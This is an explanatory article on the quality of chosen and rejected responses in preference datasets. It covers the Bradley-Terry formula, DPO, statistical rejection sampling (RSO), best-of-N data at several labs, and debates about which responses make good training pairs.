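# Quality of chosen and rejected responses in preference datasets

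## What a preference pair records and what it leaves out

A preference pair is a prompt with two responses. The one a judge marked as better is called the chosen response, and the other is the rejected response. Developers use such pairs, often tens of thousands of them, in the later stages of training a language model, when the model predicts text well but does not yet answer questions the way people want. They also use them to test models. The words "chosen" and "rejected" describe the outcome of one comparison, so a chosen response can be excellent, or it can be a bad answer paired with a worse one. Much of the disagreement about what makes good preference data starts from this ambiguity.

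### How a pair comes about

Building preference pairs requires prompts, a source of responses and a judge. The standard example is InstructGPT, a forerunner of ChatGPT that OpenAI described in *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (Ouyang, Wu and colleagues, 2022). OpenAI took most of the prompts from people using its models and sampled several responses to each prompt from its own models. Hired labellers then ranked the responses from best to worst. A ranking of four responses contains six pairs. The training set for this step covered 33,000 prompts, and most of the responses came from models that had already been trained on example answers.

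The judge can be a person, a model or a few lines of code. Lambert reports in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026) that in most of the popular datasets for training a model directly on pairs, a strong model rates the outputs of other models. In *Lecture 8* of the accompanying course, he gives an example that uses code, with a prompt that asks for a description of the ocean in lowercase letters only. The builder samples one response with that constraint in the prompt and one without it, pairs both with the full prompt, and uses code to confirm which one complies. "Chosen" then means that the response is correct, not just better than the rejected one, as it also does when a pair sets a correct mathematical solution against a wrong one. But the builder knows this only from how the pair was made, so such pairs look the same as comparisons of poems once the two kinds are mixed.

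A preference pair leaves out much of the labeller's judgement. Labellers often give a graded answer. Anthropic's early work used an eight-point scale with no midpoint, while the public comparison site Arena lets voters declare a tie. Most teams then reduce the answer to a binary choice before training and, as Lambert notes, store any ratings separately. Even the graded scale records only how much better one response is than the other, not how good either is. If the scale has no midpoint, a labeller who finds both responses useless still has to prefer one.

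Even when a builder starts from absolute scores, the resulting pairs usually record only which response was rated higher. One simple method, which Lambert illustrates with the UltraFeedback dataset, pairs the highest-rated response to a prompt with a randomly chosen lower-rated one. On a scale from 1 (incorrect or unhelpful) to 5 (excellent), a prompt with ratings of 5 and 4 and a prompt with ratings of 2 and 1 give pairs of the same form.

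Builders use the finished pairs to train a reward model, to train the policy directly, or to test either kind of model. A reward model takes in a prompt and a response and returns a score meant to predict human preference, which then guides further training. The policy is the language model itself, seen as a probability distribution over responses, and training it directly on the pairs requires no separate reward model. Ouyang and colleagues tested their policy by having labellers compare outputs, and the labellers preferred those of the largest InstructGPT model to those of GPT-3, the model it started from, 85% of the time. Builders test a reward model by counting how often it picks the chosen response in pairs outside its training data. *Statistical Rejection Sampling Improves Preference Optimization* (Liu, Zhao and colleagues, 2023) reports 73% for its reward model on summaries and 70%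 on dialogue.

### Why a constant drops out

Most of this work rests on a formula that the statisticians Bradley and Terry published in 1952. They supposed that every item has some positive strength, and that the chance of one item beating another is its share of their combined strength. If one writes the strength of a response as $e^{r}$, where the reward $r$ can be any number, the formula for two responses $y_1$ and $y_2$ to a prompt $x$ becomes

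$$P(y_1 \succ y_2 \mid x) = \frac{e^{r_1}}{e^{r_1}+e^{r_2}} = \sigma(r_1 - r_2), \qquad \sigma(z)=\frac{1}{1+e^{-z}}.$$

The left side is the probability that a judge prefers $y_1$ to $y_2$. The logistic function σ turns any number into a probability between 0 and 1.

The formula depends only on the difference between the two rewards. If two responses have rewards of 9 and 8, the difference is 1 and σ(1) is about 0.73, so a judge should pick the better one about 73% of the time. Rewards of 3 and 2 give the same probability, and adding any constant $c$ to both rewards never changes it, because $(r_1 + c) - (r_2 + c) = r_1 - r_2$. If these were marks out of ten with a pass at 5, the first pair would hold two strong answers and the second would be a both-poor pair, one in which neither response is acceptable by itself. More votes would not help to tell the pairs apart, since a thousand judges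 should split roughly 730 to 270 on each.

Training a reward model on preference pairs does not recover how good either response is in absolute terms. The usual loss for one pair is $-\log \sigma(r_c - r_r)$, where $r_c$ and $r_r$ are the model's scores for the chosen and rejected responses. The loss depends only on the difference $r_c - r_r$ and shrinks as that difference grows, so adding the same amount to both scores leaves it unchanged.

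Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023) make the point more generally in *Direct Preference Optimization*. They call two reward functions equivalent if the difference between them depends only on the prompt, and they show that equivalent reward functions imply the same preference probabilities. This difference can vary from prompt to prompt, so one could add ten points to every answer about tax law and take ten off every poem without changing any comparison within a prompt. The pairs therefore don't directly justify comparing scores across prompts either. In practice one network scores all the prompts, and its scores may well follow something like absolute quality because of how it generalises, though the loss doesn't require this.

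Researchers who need a zero point therefore have to set one themselves. Ouyang and colleagues shifted their reward model's scores so that answers written by their labellers averaged zero. Liu and colleagues gave a baseline response a score of 0 and scored every other response by its log-odds of beating the baseline, which in practice was a random response from their starting model. Only the first of these zero points is closely tied to quality, and only to the extent that the labellers wrote good answers.

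Some reward models use the scores behind the pairs. *UltraFeedback* (2023) includes a margin in the training loss equal to the absolute difference between the two annotated scores, so the model has to separate a very unequal pair by more than a close one. This restores the quality gap between the two responses but not how good either response is, because responses scored 9 and 8 get the same margin as responses scored 3 and 2 on the same scale.

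### Training the policy on pairs

Direct Preference Optimization (DPO), the method that Rafailov and colleagues introduced, trains the policy on pairs without reinforcement learning. Its starting point is the older goal of finding a policy that earns high reward without moving far from a reference policy $\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}$, the frozen model from which training starts. Distance here means KL divergence, a measure of how much two probability distributions differ, and a number β sets how heavily it counts. The best policy for that goal has a known form:

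$$\pi_r(y \mid x) = \frac{1}{Z(x)}\,\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y \mid x)\,\exp\!\left(\frac{r(x,y)}{\beta}\right).$$

Each response starts with its probability under the reference policy, a high reward multiplies that probability up, and $Z(x)$ rescales everything so that the probabilities sum to one. Solving for the reward gives

$$r(x,y) = \beta \log \frac{\pi_r(y \mid x)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y \mid x)} + \beta \log Z(x).$$

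The awkward part is $Z(x)$, a sum over every possible response, which is far too expensive to compute. But it depends on the prompt alone, so it is exactly the sort of constant that makes no difference in the Bradley-Terry formula, and it cancels when one reward is subtracted from the other. DPO works, in other words, thanks to the same invariance that hides whether the two responses are any good. With $y_c$ for the chosen response, $y_r$ for the rejected one and $\pi_\theta$ for the policy in training, the loss is

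$$\mathcal{L}_{\mathrm{DPO}} = -\mathbb{E}\left[\log \sigma\!\left(\beta \log \frac{\pi_\theta(y_c \mid x)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y_c \mid x)} - \beta \log \frac{\pi_\theta(y_r \mid x)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y_r \mid x)}\right)\right],$$

where $\mathbb{E}$ stands for the average over the dataset. Each of the two terms inside σ is an implicit reward, $\hat r$, which measures how much more likely the response has become since training began. The gradient shows what a training step does:

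$$\nabla_\theta \mathcal{L}_{\mathrm{DPO}} = -\beta\,\mathbb{E}\big[w\,(g_c - g_r)\big], \qquad w = \sigma\big(\hat r(x,y_r) - \hat r(x,y_c)\big).$$

Here $g_c$ is the gradient of the chosen response's log-probability, the direction in which the model's parameters move to make that response more likely, and $g_r$ is the corresponding gradient for the rejected response. Training moves against the gradient of the loss, so each step pushes the chosen response's probability up and the rejected response's down. The weight $w$ grows with how wrong the policy's ranking is. At the first step the policy and the reference policy are identical, so both implicit rewards are zero and every pair has a weight of 0.5, whatever the quality of its responses. Later, a pair that the policy ranks wrongly by one unit of implicit reward has a weight of 0.73, and a pair that it ranks correctly by one unit has a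 weight of 0.27. Rafailov and colleagues found that the model can degenerate without this weight.

The DPO loss depends only on the gap between the changes in the chosen and rejected responses' log-probabilities, so training can reduce the loss while making the chosen response less likely. With β = 0.1, if the log-probability of the chosen response rises by 4 and that of the rejected response falls by 4, the gap is 8 and the loss is about 0.37. The gap and the loss are the same if the chosen response falls by 2 and the rejected one falls by 10. Lambert describes this second pattern, in which both responses become less likely, as a core issue with DPO. The lost probability has to go to other responses, and the preference pair contains no information about which ones.

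Supervised fine-tuning is the plainer alternative. It trains the model to reproduce given responses, and Pan, Cai and colleagues (2025), in *What Matters in Data for DPO?*, write its loss as

$$\mathcal{L}_{\mathrm{SFT}} = -\mathbb{E}\left[\log \pi_\theta(y \mid x)\right].$$

Supervised fine-tuning on the chosen responses alone raises the probability of each one at full weight and ignores the rejected responses. The model learns to imitate the chosen text, so the absolute quality of that text matters most directly here. If the chosen response is marked 3 and the rejected one 2, supervised fine-tuning teaches the model to write responses like the one marked 3. DPO teaches it to favour the chosen response over the rejected one by more than it did at the start, which could mean more responses like the chosen one, or fewer like the rejected one and more of something else. *SuperHF* (2023) treats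 supervised fine-tuning on the preferred responses as a simple, established and stable baseline, but cites earlier evidence that a reward model makes better use of the same data because it generalises the preference signal to a wider range of text.

In practice people combine supervised fine-tuning on the chosen responses with DPO. When Rafailov and colleagues had no access to the model that had produced a dataset, they fine-tuned a reference policy on the chosen responses and ran DPO starting from that policy.

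### "Reference", "gold" and "rejection sampling"

Some terms in this field can mislead readers about quality. A reference policy is a model used as the fixed point for measuring how far training moves the policy, and it can serve that purpose even if its answers are dreadful. A reference answer is a piece of text from a person or a stronger model, and people do presume that it is good. Liu and colleagues use both terms, and write the reference answer as $y_{\mathrm{ref}}$. Their paper also reports results by "gold reward". A gold reward model is a reward model that experimenters treat as the truth when they label or grade responses, but it is still a trained model with errors of its own.

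A chosen response can become a reference answer without anyone judging whether it is good enough to be one. For their dialogue experiments, Liu and colleagues used the chosen responses from Anthropic's helpfulness data as targets for supervised fine-tuning. Those responses qualified as targets because each had won a comparison.

"Rejection sampling" has two meanings. In statistics, it means drawing from an easier distribution when the target distribution cannot be sampled directly, and keeping each draw with a probability that makes the kept draws follow the target. In papers on language models, it more often means best-of-N selection, which involves sampling N responses, scoring them with a reward model and keeping the top one, usually for fine-tuning. Liu and colleagues show that best-of-N selection is the extreme case of the statistical method, in which the reward model is trusted completely.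 Pan and colleagues use the term even more loosely, for generating several responses and selecting the best or the worst.

"Rejected" has a different meaning in preference data than in statistical sampling. A sampler discards the draws it rejects, so no model trains on them. The rejected response in a preference pair stays in the data, and training pushes the model away from it. In the method of Liu and colleagues, that response has already passed the sampler's acceptance test before it loses the comparison.

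A preference pair records which response is better but not how good either one is, so dataset builders have to decide what else to look for. There are four main views. Liu and colleagues care most about where the responses come from, and want to sample both from the distribution that training targets. Pan and colleagues argue that the quality of the chosen response sets the limit on what DPO can achieve. Supporters of what Lambert calls delta learning care more about the difference between the two responses than about which models wrote them. The fourth view is that someone has to check whether either response is acceptable before asking which is better.

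## Drawing both responses from a target distribution by rejection sampling

Liu and colleagues treat preference training as a statistical problem, in which the preference pairs are used to estimate the optimal policy, the one that best balances reward against distance from the reference policy. They argue that the best pairs for this are ones in which both responses come from the optimal policy itself. The responses in existing datasets instead come from an unknown mixture of models, which can include the starting model, earlier versions of the model in training and other developers' models. Human judgements on samples from the optimal policy are hard to get because nobody has that policy yet.

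Statistical Rejection Sampling Optimization (RSO) gets around this with a reward model. RSO trains the reward model on existing human preferences, then uses it to approximate sampling from the optimal policy and to label the new pairs. The policy then trains on those pairs with DPO's loss or a similar one. The aim is a better maximum likelihood estimate, which is the policy that makes the observed preferences most probable.

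### The target and the sampler

The target distribution is the optimal policy in the derivation of DPO, with the model after supervised fine-tuning (the SFT policy, $\pi_{\mathrm{sft}}$) as the reference policy:

$$\pi_r(y\mid x) = \frac{1}{Z(x)}\,\pi_{\mathrm{sft}}(y\mid x)\,\exp\!\left(\frac{r(x,y)}{\beta}\right).$$

With β = 0.5, raising a response's reward by one point multiplies its probability relative to the other responses by $e^{2}$, or about 7.4.

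To see why this policy is optimal, write the trade-off between reward and KL divergence as

$$J(\pi) = \mathbb{E}_{y\sim\pi}\left[r(x,y) - \beta\log\frac{\pi(y\mid x)}{\pi_{\mathrm{sft}}(y\mid x)}\right].$$

Solving the target for the reward and substituting the result into $J$ cancels the terms in $\pi_{\mathrm{sft}}$ and leaves

$$J(\pi) = \beta\log Z(x) - \beta\,\mathrm{KL}(\pi\,\|\,\pi_r).$$

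The first term doesn't depend on π. The KL divergence is zero when π equals $\pi_r$ and positive otherwise, so $\pi_r$ is the best policy.

Sampling from the target directly would require computing $Z(x)$, which rejection sampling avoids. One finds a number $M$ large enough that $M\pi_{\mathrm{sft}}$ is at least $\pi_r$ for every response, draws a response from $\pi_{\mathrm{sft}}$ (the proposal distribution), and keeps it with probability $\pi_r/(M\pi_{\mathrm{sft}})$. The chance of drawing and keeping a given response is $\pi_{\mathrm{sft}}\cdot\pi_r/(M\pi_{\mathrm{sft}}) = \pi_r/M$, which is the target probability times a constant, so the kept responses follow the target distribution.

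The smallest workable $M$ is $\exp(r_{\max}/\beta)/Z(x)$, where $r_{\max}$ is the highest reward of any response. When one divides by it, $Z(x)$ cancels again and the acceptance probability becomes

$$a(y) = \exp\!\left(\frac{r(x,y)-r_{\max}}{\beta}\right).$$

The highest reward among all possible responses is unknown, so Liu and colleagues estimate it from a sample. Their procedure for one prompt is as follows.

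1. Draw 64 candidates from the SFT policy.
2. Score each candidate by its log-odds of beating a baseline response, according to the reward model.
3. Take the highest score among the remaining candidates as $r_{\max}$, go through those candidates, and keep each one with probability $a(y)$.
4. Remove the kept candidates, recompute the maximum and make another pass, until eight responses are in hand.
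5. Sort the eight into four pairs and let the reward model choose the winner of each.

In the paper's algorithm, the sampler takes the maximum over only the responses it has not yet accepted, so the maximum can change after every acceptance. The published code updates it at the start of each pass, with nearly the same effect. Liu and colleagues prove that, as the number of candidates goes to infinity, the procedure yields distinct samples from the target, with an expected acceptance rate equal to the average of $a(y)$ under the SFT policy. With 64 candidates, the samples match the target approximately. They also draw the candidates with settings that favour likely words, so the proposal distribution is somewhat narrower than the SFT policy.

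### A batch of four candidates

Suppose that four candidates have rewards of 2, 1.5, 1 and 0. The acceptance probabilities on the first pass depend on β like this:

| Reward | β = 0.05 | β = 0.5 | β = 5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 1.5 | 0.00005 | 0.37 | 0.90 |
| 1 | almost 0 | 0.14 | 0.82 |
| 0 | almost 0 | 0.02 | 0.67 |

As β approaches 0, the acceptance probability of every candidate except the best also approaches 0. The sampler takes the best response, recomputes the maximum over the rest, and repeats until it has the $k$ highest-scoring of the $N$ candidates. When $k = 1$, this is best-of-N selection. As β goes to infinity, all the acceptance probabilities approach 1, so the sampler keeps whatever it draws and the data are ordinary samples from the SFT policy. Liu and colleagues interpret β as a measure of distrust in the reward model, to be set low when the model is accurate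 and high when it isn't. Among 0, 0.05, 0.5 and 5, they found that 0.5 worked best on summaries.

Recomputing the maximum after each pass can raise the remaining candidates' chances of acceptance. If the first pass at β = 0.5 keeps only the top candidate, the new maximum is 1.5 and the remaining probabilities become 1, 0.37 and 0.05. The candidate that had a 37% chance in the first pass is now certain to be accepted. Sampling four responses from four candidates therefore returns all of them, however bad the last one is.

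Lowering every reward by 5, to −3, −3.5, −4 and −5, leaves the differences between them unchanged, so the whole table stays the same. Because these rewards are log-odds against a baseline, a response with a reward of 2 should beat the baseline 88% of the time, and one with a reward of −3 only about 5% of the time. The sampler accepts both with certainty because each is the best of its batch. This helps when the baseline, which Liu and colleagues pick at random, is unusually strong, since that would lower all the scores together without affecting which candidates are accepted. But it also means that the sampler accepts poor responses as easily as good ones if the whole batch is poor, and that it always accepts at least one.

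Rejection sampling can select responses by an outside standard instead of a reward model. *Q-Reflector* (2026), which trains a model to give verdicts on actions in graphical interfaces, does this with audited labels and calls the procedure "rejection-sampled DPO". It samples five responses for each action, then pairs a chosen response whose verdict matches the label with a rejected response that gives the opposite verdict. If either kind is missing, it discards the action. The 880 actions yielded 559 pairs, so at least 321 actions produced none. The labels cover only the verdict, and *Q-Reflector* didn't score the reasoning behind it.

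### Results on summaries and dialogue

Liu and colleagues compared three sources of pairs. "Direct" data are the original human comparisons, as in ordinary DPO. For "sft-sample-rank" data, they drew responses from the SFT policy and labelled them with the reward model. For "rso-sample-rank" data, they added the rejection step. The policy was a T5 model with 770 million parameters, and the reward model was a T5 model with 11 billion. The tasks were summarising Reddit posts (the TL;DR dataset, with 93,000 human preferences) and answering users in Anthropic's helpfulness dialogues.

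The first three columns below show win rates against the reference answer, in per cent, as judged by the reward model used in training (the proxy), by a separate gold reward model, and by PaLM 2-L, a large language model from Google. The last two columns come from human raters, who picked the best of the three systems' responses and scored each from 1 to 5. All rows use DPO's loss.

| Task and source of pairs | Proxy reward | Gold reward | Language model | Chosen by people | Human score |
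|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Summaries, direct | 84.4 | 76.1 | 67.7 | 21% | 3.84 |
| Summaries, sft-sample-rank | 88.6 | 78.1 | 69.0 | 10% | 3.74 |
| Summaries, rso-sample-rank | 92.4 | 82.2 | 71.9 | 48% | 4.02 |
| Dialogue, direct | 51.6 | 36.1 | 24.0 | 15% | 3.04 |
| Dialogue, sft-sample-rank | 85.1 | 58.7 | 39.6 | 22% | 3.21 |
| Dialogue, rso-sample-rank | 86.9 | 59.2 | 41.0 | 31% | 3.37 |

RSO scores highest on every measure, but only part of its gain comes from the rejection step. On dialogue, most of the gain comes from replacing the original pairs with the model's own responses, which raises the gold win rate from 36% to 59%. The rejection step then adds half a percentage point. That replacement changes both the responses, which now come from the SFT policy, and the labels, which now come from the reward model. On summaries, the rejection step accounts for a larger share of the gain,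 and the human raters liked plain SFT samples less than the original data.

On summaries, Liu and colleagues also tried replacing rejection sampling with a knockout tournament among all 64 candidates, which makes high-scoring responses appear more often in the data. The tournament's win rate under the language-model judge was 71.1%, compared with 71.9% for RSO and 68.8% when the 64 candidates were paired at random with no further rounds. Much of RSO's advantage on this task may therefore come from favouring high-reward responses rather than from the particular shape of the target distribution.

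The gains persisted with an 11-billion-parameter policy but were much larger on dialogue than on summaries. The judge's win rates for the three sources were 85.0%, 85.7% and 86.0% on summaries, where there was little room for improvement, and 52.8%, 66.8% and 70.3% on dialogue. Sampling and ranking took less than a tenth of the total training time.

The best-performing settings also depart from the theory. Under the maximum likelihood argument, the strength setting in the loss, which Liu and colleagues call γ, should equal β, so that the loss has its optimum at the distribution the sampler draws from. They found that γ = 0.05 worked best, alongside β = 0.5 in the sampler. Taken literally, these values put the optimum at a much sharper distribution than the one that supplied the pairs.

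In absolute terms, the dialogue responses were middling. The best of the three human scores in the table was 3.37 out of 5, and the RSO policy beat the dataset's chosen responses only 41% of the time according to the language-model judge. In one example from the paper, a user asks for the fastest way to send a letter. The SFT policy's response explains how to send an email. The RSO policy's response recommends First Class mail, which takes a few days, and suggests express mail for sending a large letter to several people. It is the most helpful of the four responses, as Liu and colleagues say, but it doesn't answer the question correctly.

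### Best-of-N data at OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta

The β → 0 version came first and was in use for some time before anyone connected it to the statistical method. *WebGPT* (2021), an OpenAI paper on a model that answers questions by browsing the web, already called best-of-N selection "rejection sampling". People preferred the best of 64 answers to a single answer from the same model 68% of the time. The selection happened when the model answered and didn't change the model.

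Anthropic used rejection sampling to collect some of the preference data in *Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2022). Crowdworkers chatted with a model and picked one of two responses at each turn. The initial dataset, collected without rejection sampling, had 44,000 helpfulness comparisons and 42,000 from attempts to provoke harmful answers. Anthropic trained a preference model (its name for a reward model) on this dataset. A 52-billion-parameter language model then generated several responses, usually 16, and the preference model selected the one to show. This produced another 52,000 helpfulness comparisons and 2,000 from attempts to provoke harmful answers. Both responses in a comparison could come from this system, so a rejected response in this part of the data may well have been the preference model's top choice out of 16.

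For *Llama 2* (2023), Meta sampled $K$ answers to each prompt from the latest model, scored them with the best available reward model, and fine-tuned on the top one, which the paper calls "the new gold standard". That answer is only the best of the $K$ sampled. Up to the fourth version of its chat model, Meta used this method alone, then added reinforcement learning. It sampled from the 70-billion-parameter model and trained the smaller models on the results. At first Meta trained each version only on samples from the previous one, and the third version got worse at some tasks, such as writing rhyming poems. Meta then added top samples from all the earlier versions, which it says fixed the problem, though it gives no figures.

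This process also produces preference pairs, because the responses not selected as best can serve as rejected ones. *The Llama 3 Herd of Models* (2024) reports using them this way in Meta's image-and-text data. The chosen and rejected responses in such pairs come from the same model but from different parts of its quality range, whereas RSO applies the same filter to both.

Lambert, in his book chapter *Rejection Sampling*, calls the method one of the most widely used and least documented in preference training, with no standard implementation and no accepted explanation of why it works so well. He suggests training a second model on randomly selected responses from the same batches as a check. If the model trained on reward-selected responses doesn't beat it, the reward model isn't contributing anything on those prompts. He also describes selecting the top-scoring responses across all prompts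 instead of the best response for each prompt. In his example of five prompts with four responses each, this drops the prompt whose best response scored only 0.6 and takes two responses from a prompt with higher-scoring responses. This comes closer to an absolute standard, but it depends on scores being comparable across prompts, which training the reward model on pairs doesn't guarantee.

### What has to hold for the samples to be good

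The target rescales the SFT policy's probabilities, so a response that the SFT policy would never write also has zero probability under the target. The proposal therefore has to be able to generate good responses. Similarly, Pan and colleagues point out that DPO's loss contains no explicit signal to make high-reward responses more likely if they are missing from the data.

The best evidence on how widely this applies comes from Sun, Li and colleagues (2025), *Is On-Policy Data always the Best Choice*. They used DPO to train three models on either responses from the model being trained (on-policy data) or existing responses to the same prompts from the UltraFeedback dataset. The same preference model labelled both sets. They then measured length-corrected win rates on AlpacaEval 2.0, which compares a model's answers with reference responses.

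| Model | Before training | After existing responses | After its own responses |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3-8B-Instruct | 24.6 | 27.7 | 34.0 |
| Zephyr-7B | 8.1 | 20.8 | 13.7 |
| Phi-2 (2.7B) | 5.8 | 6.0 | 4.2 |

Training on its own responses improved Llama-3 three times as much as training on existing responses from other models. For Zephyr the improvement was less than half as large, and Phi-2 got slightly worse when trained on its own responses. The order of training also mattered. Zephyr reached 33.3% when a round on existing responses was followed by a round on its own, and 23.8% after two rounds on existing responses. Sun and colleagues conclude that models need diverse responses first and high-quality ones later. None of these runs included a rejection step, so they test only RSO's proposal distribution. But rejection sampling can only select from responses drawn from that distribution,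 and the Zephyr results suggest that a weak model needs to train on outside responses before its own are worth filtering.

RSO uses the same reward model to accept responses and to rank them, so the model also has to rank the candidates correctly. Many of the pairs contain two high-scoring responses that are close together, the kind that reward models rank least accurately. The reward model in *Llama 2* agreed with annotators on 81% of helpfulness pairs in which they found one response significantly better, but on only 55% of those in which the difference was negligible. *Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* reports that accuracy also falls when both responses have high scores, partly because such pairs are close together and partly because the training data contain few of them.

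The exponential amplifies the reward model's errors. At β = 0.5, a response that the reward model overrates by one point gets 7.4 times its proper weight in the target. A single overrated response can also set the maximum and cause the sampler to reject better ones, at least until the sampler accepts it and recomputes the maximum. The overrated response still ends up in the data, probably as a chosen response. How often such errors occur and how they affect training are questions about gold and proxy reward models in general.

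A larger candidate set is also more likely to contain a good answer. If the SFT policy writes a good answer to a prompt 5% of the time, a batch of 64 has a 96% chance of containing at least one. That chance falls to 47% if the policy does so 1% of the time, and to 6% if it does so 0.1% of the time. With Anthropic's usual 16 samples, the chance in the 1% case is 15%. *Llama 2* shows the benefit of drawing more samples, as the best reward in a batch keeps rising between 1 and 100 samples while the median stays flat.

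*Provably avoiding over-optimization in Direct Preference Optimization without knowing the data distribution* (2026) proposes a sampler that works on the same principle and bounds the number of draws it needs. Getting a valid sample with probability 1 − δ takes at most log(1/δ)/$s$ draws, where $s$ is in effect the chance of accepting any one draw. For 95% confidence and an acceptance chance of 1%, that is about 300 draws. The acceptance chance is low, and sampling is slow, on prompts where several trained models have no likely answer in common. RSO does not have this problem because it takes its maximum from the candidates it has. If a small batch contains no good candidates, the maximum is low and the sampler still finishes on time.

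### Does the source of the pairs matter at all?

A more basic objection is that the maximum likelihood estimator doesn't require pairs from the optimal policy, although Liu and colleagues' abstract claims it does. They note themselves that their equation for the probability that one response beats another doesn't depend on the distribution the responses come from. Fitting the DPO loss to labelled pairs from any source is therefore already maximum likelihood, just as a logistic regression of illness on age is valid whatever the mix of ages in the study. Given unlimited data and a policy flexible enough to represent the optimum, every source that gives each response some chance of appearing leads to the same answer.

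*The Crucial Role of Samplers in Online Direct Preference Optimization* (Shi, Zhou and Du, 2024) analyses an idealised version of this case, with exact gradients and a separate parameter for every response. DPO still reaches its optimum when both responses are drawn uniformly at random, and the error after $T$ steps is at most $0.588^{T}$, or about half a per cent after ten steps. The paper's own sampler converges much faster, with an error that roughly squares at each step once it is small. In this setting, the choice of sampler affects how fast DPO converges but not the optimum it reaches.

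Real preference datasets are finite, and a finite set of pairs pins down the rewards of the responses it contains. If these are mostly responses that a good policy would never produce, the reward estimates will be imprecise for the responses it would produce. Comparisons are also more informative when the two responses have similar rewards. If the rewards differ by $d$, a label carries $\sigma(d)(1-\sigma(d))$ of statistical information about that difference, which is 0.25 when $d$ is 0 and about 0.018 when $d$ is 4. Pairs from the target distribution tend to have high rewards that are close together, so each honest label on them carries a lot of information.

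This calculation assumes honest labels, meaning ones that follow the true preference probabilities, but reward models do little better than chance on close pairs. Collecting more pairs won't average out the errors, because the same model will repeat them. The sampling part of the finite-data argument for RSO is therefore sound, but its practical value depends on a labeller that is accurate on close pairs. Human labels on RSO's pairs would test this, although Liu and colleagues used people only to grade the final responses.

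The objection itself relies on the assumption that preferences follow the Bradley-Terry formula. Chen, He and colleagues (2026), in *How Sampling Shapes LLM Alignment*, call the resulting independence from the sampling distribution "fragile". They study Identity Preference Optimization, a relative of DPO that doesn't assume the formula. Its solution multiplies each response's reference probability by a factor that grows with its average win rate against the sampled responses, so the solution depends on which responses are sampled.

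The sampling distribution can change which response training favours. Suppose response A beats both B and C 60% of the time, and B beats C 90% of the time. A is the best response because it beats each of the others. But if all three are equally common in the data, B has the higher average win rate (60% to A's 57%, counting a response against itself as 50%), and training favours B because it beats the weak response C so often. If A and B each make up 45% of the data and C 10%, A leads by 56% to 50%. Chen and colleagues prove that whenever one response beats all the others, some sampling distribution gives it the highest average win rate, and that distributions which favour better responses can do this. This supports something like RSO without relying on maximum likelihood.

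### Sampling the two responses from different places

Even if the source of the responses matters, several analyses suggest that the best sampler doesn't draw both from the target. The fast sampler of Shi and colleagues mixes uniform pairs with pairs in which one response comes from a distribution tilted towards high reward and the other from one tilted towards low reward. *PILAF* (2025) samples from two variants of the current policy, one tilted towards responses the policy already prefers and one tilted away from them. It claims that, with a slightly modified loss, this scheme is optimal for both optimisation and statistics. *Differential Information Distribution* (2025) supposes that the chosen responses come from the reference policy and shows that only one distribution of rejected responses then leads DPO to the target. With the target defined above, that distribution is proportional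 to $\pi_{\mathrm{sft}}(y\mid x)\exp(-r(x,y))$, so the rejected responses should be worse on average than the reference policy's.

These results rest on different assumptions and don't support a single recipe, but they all favor drawing the two responses from different distributions. Liu and colleagues' claim that RSO is the best solution holds only among the three sources they compared. Recent work has kept random acceptance but applied it in different ways. *Ada-RS* (2026), which teaches a model when to reason at length before answering, draws equal numbers of responses with and without reasoning and applies the acceptance test to pairs instead of single responses.

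Liu and colleagues ran one round of RSO, but say that it could run for several, with each new policy supplying the next round's candidates. Chen and colleagues model such loops and find that the policy can keep oscillating when preferences are circular, as in rock-paper-scissors, or put nearly all its probability on one response when preferences are consistent. Both outcomes become more likely with stronger updates, a larger share of on-policy samples and a reference policy that follows the current one closely. They checked this with simulations on human ratings of four responses per prompt, in which 4,924 sets of preferences were consistent and 118 circular. The simulations didn't include a language model, so they don't show how many rounds a real one could go through before its responses became too alike to make useful pairs.

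## The view that the chosen response sets the limit

Liu and colleagues filter both responses in a pair the same way. Pan and colleagues argue that the chosen response deserves most of the effort, and that the quality of the rejected one matters much less once the two are clearly different. Their experiments support this better than their three theorems do, because the theorem that comes closest to establishing a limit also allows a policy to become much better than its chosen responses.

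### Responses missing from the data

If an excellent answer to a prompt never appears in any preference pair, a step of gradient descent on the DPO loss leaves its probability unchanged, according to Theorem 4.1 in the paper.

The proof assigns each response its own log-ratio, $\log(\pi_\theta/\pi_{\mathrm{ref}})$, and updates each log-ratio separately. An absent response doesn't enter the loss, so its update is zero. A lookup table with one entry per response would learn this way, but a language model uses the same parameters for every response. With $w$, $g_c$ and $g_r$ as in the DPO gradient, a small step of size α on one pair changes the log-probability of any response $y$ by about

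$$\Delta \log \pi_\theta(y\mid x) \approx \alpha\beta\, w\,\nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(y\mid x)\cdot(g_c - g_r).$$

This is zero only if the gradient for $y$ is at right angles to $g_c - g_r$. An answer that appears in no pair becomes more likely if its gradient resembles that of the chosen response. Theorem 4.1 therefore doesn't hold when responses share parameters. If it did, preference training would be of little use, since almost everything a model writes after training is missing from its preference data.

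The theorem isn't quite right for a lookup table either, because probabilities have to sum to one. Suppose the chosen response has a probability of 10%, the rejected one 40% and an absent good answer 50%. If a training step multiplies the chosen response's probability by $e^{0.1}$ and the rejected one's by $e^{-0.1}$, rescaling the total to one raises the absent answer to about 51%. Rescaling multiplies the probability of every absent response by the same factor, whether the response is good or bad. The theorem is therefore still right that training on the pairs doesn't make good absent responses more likely relative to bad ones.

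Shifting probability to responses absent from the dataset can also do harm. *The Importance of Online Data* (2024) gives an example with three responses, one of which the reference policy never produces. With β = 0.1, a policy can match the true rewards of the other two with an error of only 0.01 in each and still give the third nearly 10% of its probability. Adding a KL penalty to DPO, computed on the policy's own samples to discourage such shifts, raised the length-corrected AlpacaEval 2.0 win rate of Llama-3-8B-Instruct from 28.4% to 30.7%. *Reinforcement Learning for Scalable and Trustworthy Intelligent Systems* (2026) describes a related "squeezing effect", in which DPO moves probability from nearly all responses to the one that was already most likely under the policy.

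A weaker claim than Theorem 4.1 is easier to defend. In *Understanding the Impact of Sampling Quality in Direct Preference Optimization*, Kim, Bai and colleagues (2025) find in a simplified model that more frequent high-quality responses strengthen the gradient signal and make learning more effective. Two of them also worked on the paper by Pan and colleagues.

Pan and colleagues show that a response in the data becomes more likely when it wins more of its comparisons than the policy's implicit rewards predict. At the first step, the predicted chance of winning is 50% in every comparison, so a response that wins 80% of the time becomes more likely, whether it is an excellent answer that beats good ones or a weak answer that beats terrible ones. This result relies on the same separate updates as Theorem 4.1.

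### What the optimum looks like

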